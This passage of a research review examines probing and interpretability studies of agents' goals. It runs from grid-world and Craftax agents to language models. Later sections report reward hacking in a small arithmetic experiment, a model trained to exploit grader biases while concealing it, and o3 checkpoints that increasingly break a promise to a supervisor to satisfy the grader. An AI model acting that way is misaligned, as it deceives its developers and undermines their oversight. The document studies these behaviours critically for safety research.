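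The transplants can't distinguish these possibilities, because a planning agent would also go after cows if killing them had become more valuable to it. A better test would use an obstacle that never appeared during the extra training. If the only cow stood behind rock, a planner might make a pickaxe first, whereas an agent with a stronger reflex to approach cows would probably walk up to the rock.

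The probes may also have failed because the network encodes goals in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Bush and colleagues assumed linear coding in Sokoban but noted that other agents may require non-linear probes. Non-linear probes would need to be compared with equally flexible probes on the raw observation.

The researcher may also have probed for the wrong things. Bush and colleagues had this problem when they moved from Sokoban to a small version of Pac-Man. They found little when they probed for the agent's future path, which had worked well in Sokoban. They eventually found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Even this seemed to be only a correlate of the real plan, which often extended to a particular pill or ghost whose distance varied. The Craftax agent might likewise organise its behaviour around something other than the next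 achievement or item, such as a stretch of terrain to explore.

A third possibility is that the goal never changes. A probe can only find a variable that varies across examples. If the agent always pursues the same mixture of achievements, that mixture could be built into its weights, and its activations would only need to track what the agent should do in the current situation. The successful transplants are as consistent with this possibility as with reflexes.

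### What the current observation leaves out

The need to remember facts that are out of view does not explain why the Sokoban probes succeeded, since Craftax has this need and Sokoban does not. The Sokoban board shows everything relevant to the future, so the game has no hidden task state. Bush and colleagues also found signs of the same kind of plan in an agent with no memory, where the plan developed from layer to layer within a single step. Craftax shows only the player's surroundings, and *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the game, lists memory among the abilities tested by the game's predecessor, Crafter.

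Sokoban requires a long calculation. The board determines which routes work, but a linear probe on the board cannot find them, and the recurrent agent often needs several steps to do so. The agent therefore carries an unfinished plan from one step to the next. It could work out the plan again from the board, but the current observation does not supply that information in usable form.

In Craftax, an agent must also remember other things, such as where it last saw iron. The four probes instead predicted what the agent would do next, which was mostly predictable from its inventory and surroundings. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of Crafter that hides the inventory. An agent trained on it would have to remember what it had collected, so a probe on the raw observation should do much worse. If a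 probe on the network still did well, that would be evidence that the network stores a memory of the task state.

To force the agent to remember a goal, the designers would have to hide the goal too. A cue could set the goal for each episode, as in the test suggested for Heist, but it would have to disappear after the start, and the network must not be able to retrieve it from a store of past observations. Two agents given different cues would then have to rely on memory to act differently in identical surroundings with identical inventories.

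## Reading task states and goals in language-model agents

The Sokoban and Craftax agents got their goals only from training. A language-model agent also receives a written goal in its prompt, which usually stays in its context at every step. Researchers studying its internal representations have to distinguish the goal in the prompt from any goals the model learned in training.

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict text and then often train it by reward. In the second stage, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and a grader scores the finished response. The grader may be another network that predicts people's preferences, or a program that runs tests on the model's code. In one common method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training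 algorithm compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of four responses earn 1 and the others earn 0, $A_i$ is 0.5 for the first two and −0.5 for the others. If all four earn 1, every $A_i$ is 0 and nothing changes. The group average replaces the critic, so this method has no value output for researchers to examine.

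In a maze, the possible goals are places, so a researcher can move the cheese away from the corner to test which one the agent is seeking. A coding assistant's goals are harder to tell apart. It might be trying to do what the user asked, what the developer intended or what the grader rewards, and all three usually call for the same code. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that even "seeking reward" is too broad a description, because several similar motivations are about as plausible.

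### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, avoided this difficulty by giving a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a grid square to reach. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At every step it received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and chose one of four moves. The prompt named the goal and asked for the shortest route, so the study tests how the model handles a goal stated in words, not one learned through reward training.

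The model chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

In another test, when a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of trials, but picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the agent picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The paper does not report how often the agent took that route when the key was absent, which is needed to judge this bias.

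Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which describes how keys and doors work and includes a line, marked "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Running the same grids without that line would show how much of the detour comes from the prompt.

### What the probes recovered

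The researchers took activations from the last tokens before the model began to reason and from the last tokens before it gave its answer. These tokens are the same for every grid, so any information in their activations about a particular grid must come from earlier in the text.

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
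| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |

For the first row, the probe used the activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. It correctly labelled the goal's cell 83 to 99 percent of the time and the agent's cell 72 to 100 percent, depending on grid size, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Its top prediction for each was on average less than two steps from the correct cell. It located walls less accurately.

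A linear probe was right only 39 percent of the time, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But their linear probe could not have succeeded. With activations $h$ and coordinates $(x, y)$, its score for "agent" is

$$w^{\top} h + u\,x + v\,y + c$$

The difference between two cells' scores does not depend on $h$, so changing the activations cannot change which cell scores highest. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Sokoban study, would be a fair test.

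Another probe predicted ten moves at once. Before the agent began reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among four directions. But if the goal lies down and to the right in an open room, guessing between only those two directions would get five moves right about 3 percent of the time. Much of what looks like a plan may therefore be information about where the goal is.

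The researchers also used the decoded maps to interpret the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on the decoded one, which they take as a sign that the agent often acted sensibly on a faulty picture of the grid. However, the probe also makes errors, and a randomly distorted map would make some wrong moves look right too. The real grid accounted for more of the agent's moves (87 percent, averaged over grid sizes) than the decoded maps did (82.5 percent).

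Interventions did not locate the information either. Arghal and colleagues patched in activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once always changed it, but that replaces everything the network computed about the grid, which is close to giving it a different grid.

No probe could have predicted the detour to the key, because the cell probe had no category for a key and the researchers ran the cell and plan probes only on grids with a single goal. They could add a key category and run the plan probe on grids with a useless key, then check whether activity before the first wrong move predicts the detour better than the key's distance does. Finding the key's position alone would reveal only a target signal.

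The study also does not show whether the model infers hidden task states, because the whole grid was visible. When the researchers hid unexplored cells, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also backtracked needlessly. Both models reasoned mostly about the current position and seldom about earlier moves, so the researchers left the partly hidden grid for later work.

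### Success and failure at each step

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, studied agents that did have to search for things. Their tasks came from two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld, with simple experiments, and ALFWorld, with household chores such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on a shelf. The agent was Llama-2-7B, which the researchers trained to imitate expert demonstrations rather than to maximize reward.

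To judge each step, they let the agent continue from that point $N$ times and averaged the final rewards:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\bigl(\tau_t, e^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the episode so far and $e^{(i)}$ is one sampled continuation. They labelled a step a success if this average was typical of successful steps and atypical of failing ones, and a failure in the opposite case. They left a step unlabelled if its average was typical of both. Linear probes then predicted the label from the agent's activations.

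The average $\hat r_t$ is an undiscounted estimate of the value $V^{\pi}$, so the probe's output is a coarse value estimate, high or low. But the researchers fitted this estimate after training, and the agent has no critic of its own. Like the agents in *Represented but Not Used*, it may not act on the information the probe decodes.

The accuracies are also uncertain. In ALFWorld they ranged from 60 to 95 percent, and all were multiples of 5, which suggests only 20 test cases per step. With so few cases, a score of 75 percent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 50 to 90 percent. The ScienceWorld probes scored higher, mostly above 90 percent on one set of tasks and between 50 and 100 percent on another. It is unclear which set was the familiar one, because the paper pairs an accuracy of 100 percent with an F1 score of 0.67, which is impossible unless the labels are swapped in some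 of its tables.

At the first step after the opening instructions, the ScienceWorld probes were right every time. The agent had hardly acted by then, so the probes' accuracy may reflect only which kinds of task it usually completes. A probe on the task description would provide the missing baseline.

Kaur and colleagues also added the "success" direction to the agent's activity at the third step, which improved its performance in ScienceWorld by 1.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent from further training on preferred and rejected attempts. They call the steering result preliminary. Adding a random direction of the same size would help show whether the small gain came from the "success" direction itself.

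### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A researcher who has the model from before and after a stage of training can look for what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on one narrow subject. The method runs both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averages the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

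$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \bigl(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

The researchers identified the words that this difference most strongly promotes. They also added the difference to the model's activity while the model was writing. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns. GPT-5, working as an automated investigator, was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of fine-tuning when it had these results as when it could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details.

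Most of these traces reveal a subject rather than a goal. One case comes closer to a preference. A model came to favour cats after training only on lists of numbers, and the difference still pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

Narrow fine-tuning may make such traces unusually easy to find. If every training example is about cakes, the network can do better on all of them by developing a constant bias toward cakes, which appears even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data and better on other text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened what the model was supposed to learn. Reward training on thousands of varied tasks has no single subject to produce such a bias, so a goal learned that way might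 leave no comparable trace.

Models whose hidden objective is known to researchers can serve as a further test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of one such model, which exploits biases in the networks that score responses and conceals that it does so. Four teams had investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Before treating success on such a model as evidence about ordinary reward training, researchers should check whether its special training left the same kind of trace as ordinary reward training does.

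### A hack that was visible in the output

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher looked for reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in the grader. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18. The grader accepted the correct answer, −5, but also accepted 55, the result of adding all three numbers.

At first the model never found the fault. The researcher then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time.

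Given one hacked and one honest response, the best linear probe scored the hacked one higher 99.8 percent of the time. But using only the size of the answer gave 98 percent, and comparing the answer with the hint identified every hack. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's figure was only 56.5 percent, close to chance.

The researcher then required the model to show its working, hoping that it would invent plausible steps leading to the hinted answer. Instead, it learned to do the sums honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it doesn't show that disguised hacks are rare in general. But it shows that near-perfect accuracy at detecting hacks is of little use if anyone can get the same information from the output. The relevant baseline for a reward hack is therefore the finished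 response, as the raw input was for the Craftax agent.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the problem to the coin agent's. A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developers act alike as long as the same behavior satisfies both the grader and the developers. The researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader, because they could not move the grader the way one moves a coin.

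Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the method. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy's work has the feature, the measure is

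$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over that of users and developers. The test has to change both preferences together, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users and developers like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt also fails, because models may recognise the test and respond according to what the evaluator seems to want.

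The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
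|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training. The corresponding figure changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. Later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to documents in general.

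Training on the documents is a form of narrow fine-tuning, and the researchers left out the ordinary text that would reduce its side effects. The comparison removes part of this problem because both copies are trained on documents about the same parties and features, with only the preferences swapped. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the documents could favour one party, though these would not easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the rise was weaker on some tasks.

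The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The test also does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

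### What a probe would have to add

The contrastive test requires new training for every belief it changes. A probe could be useful if it worked on the original model during ordinary tasks, where the same actions satisfy both the grader and the developers, so behaviour doesn't show which one the model is following. The probe would have to predict better than the model's written reasoning which checkpoints will follow the grader when the two conflict. There is some room to improve on that reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

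Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without showing this in its written reasoning. This awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the card, linear probes also distinguished environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

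This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the activity could represent either what the model knows about the grader or a motive to satisfy it. An honest model might also represent its grader, and a model that knows less about what the grader checks will earn less reward whatever its goal. The same ambiguity applied to the maze agent's cheese channels.

Combining the two methods could help answer this question. Researchers could steer against the grader's representation in both copies of the late o3 checkpoint, which hold opposite beliefs about the grader. If the 78-point difference disappeared and the copies could no longer report what the grader rewards, the edit would have removed that information. If both copies could still report it and solve the tasks, but now followed the leadership's preference, the edit would have changed whose preferences the model follows.
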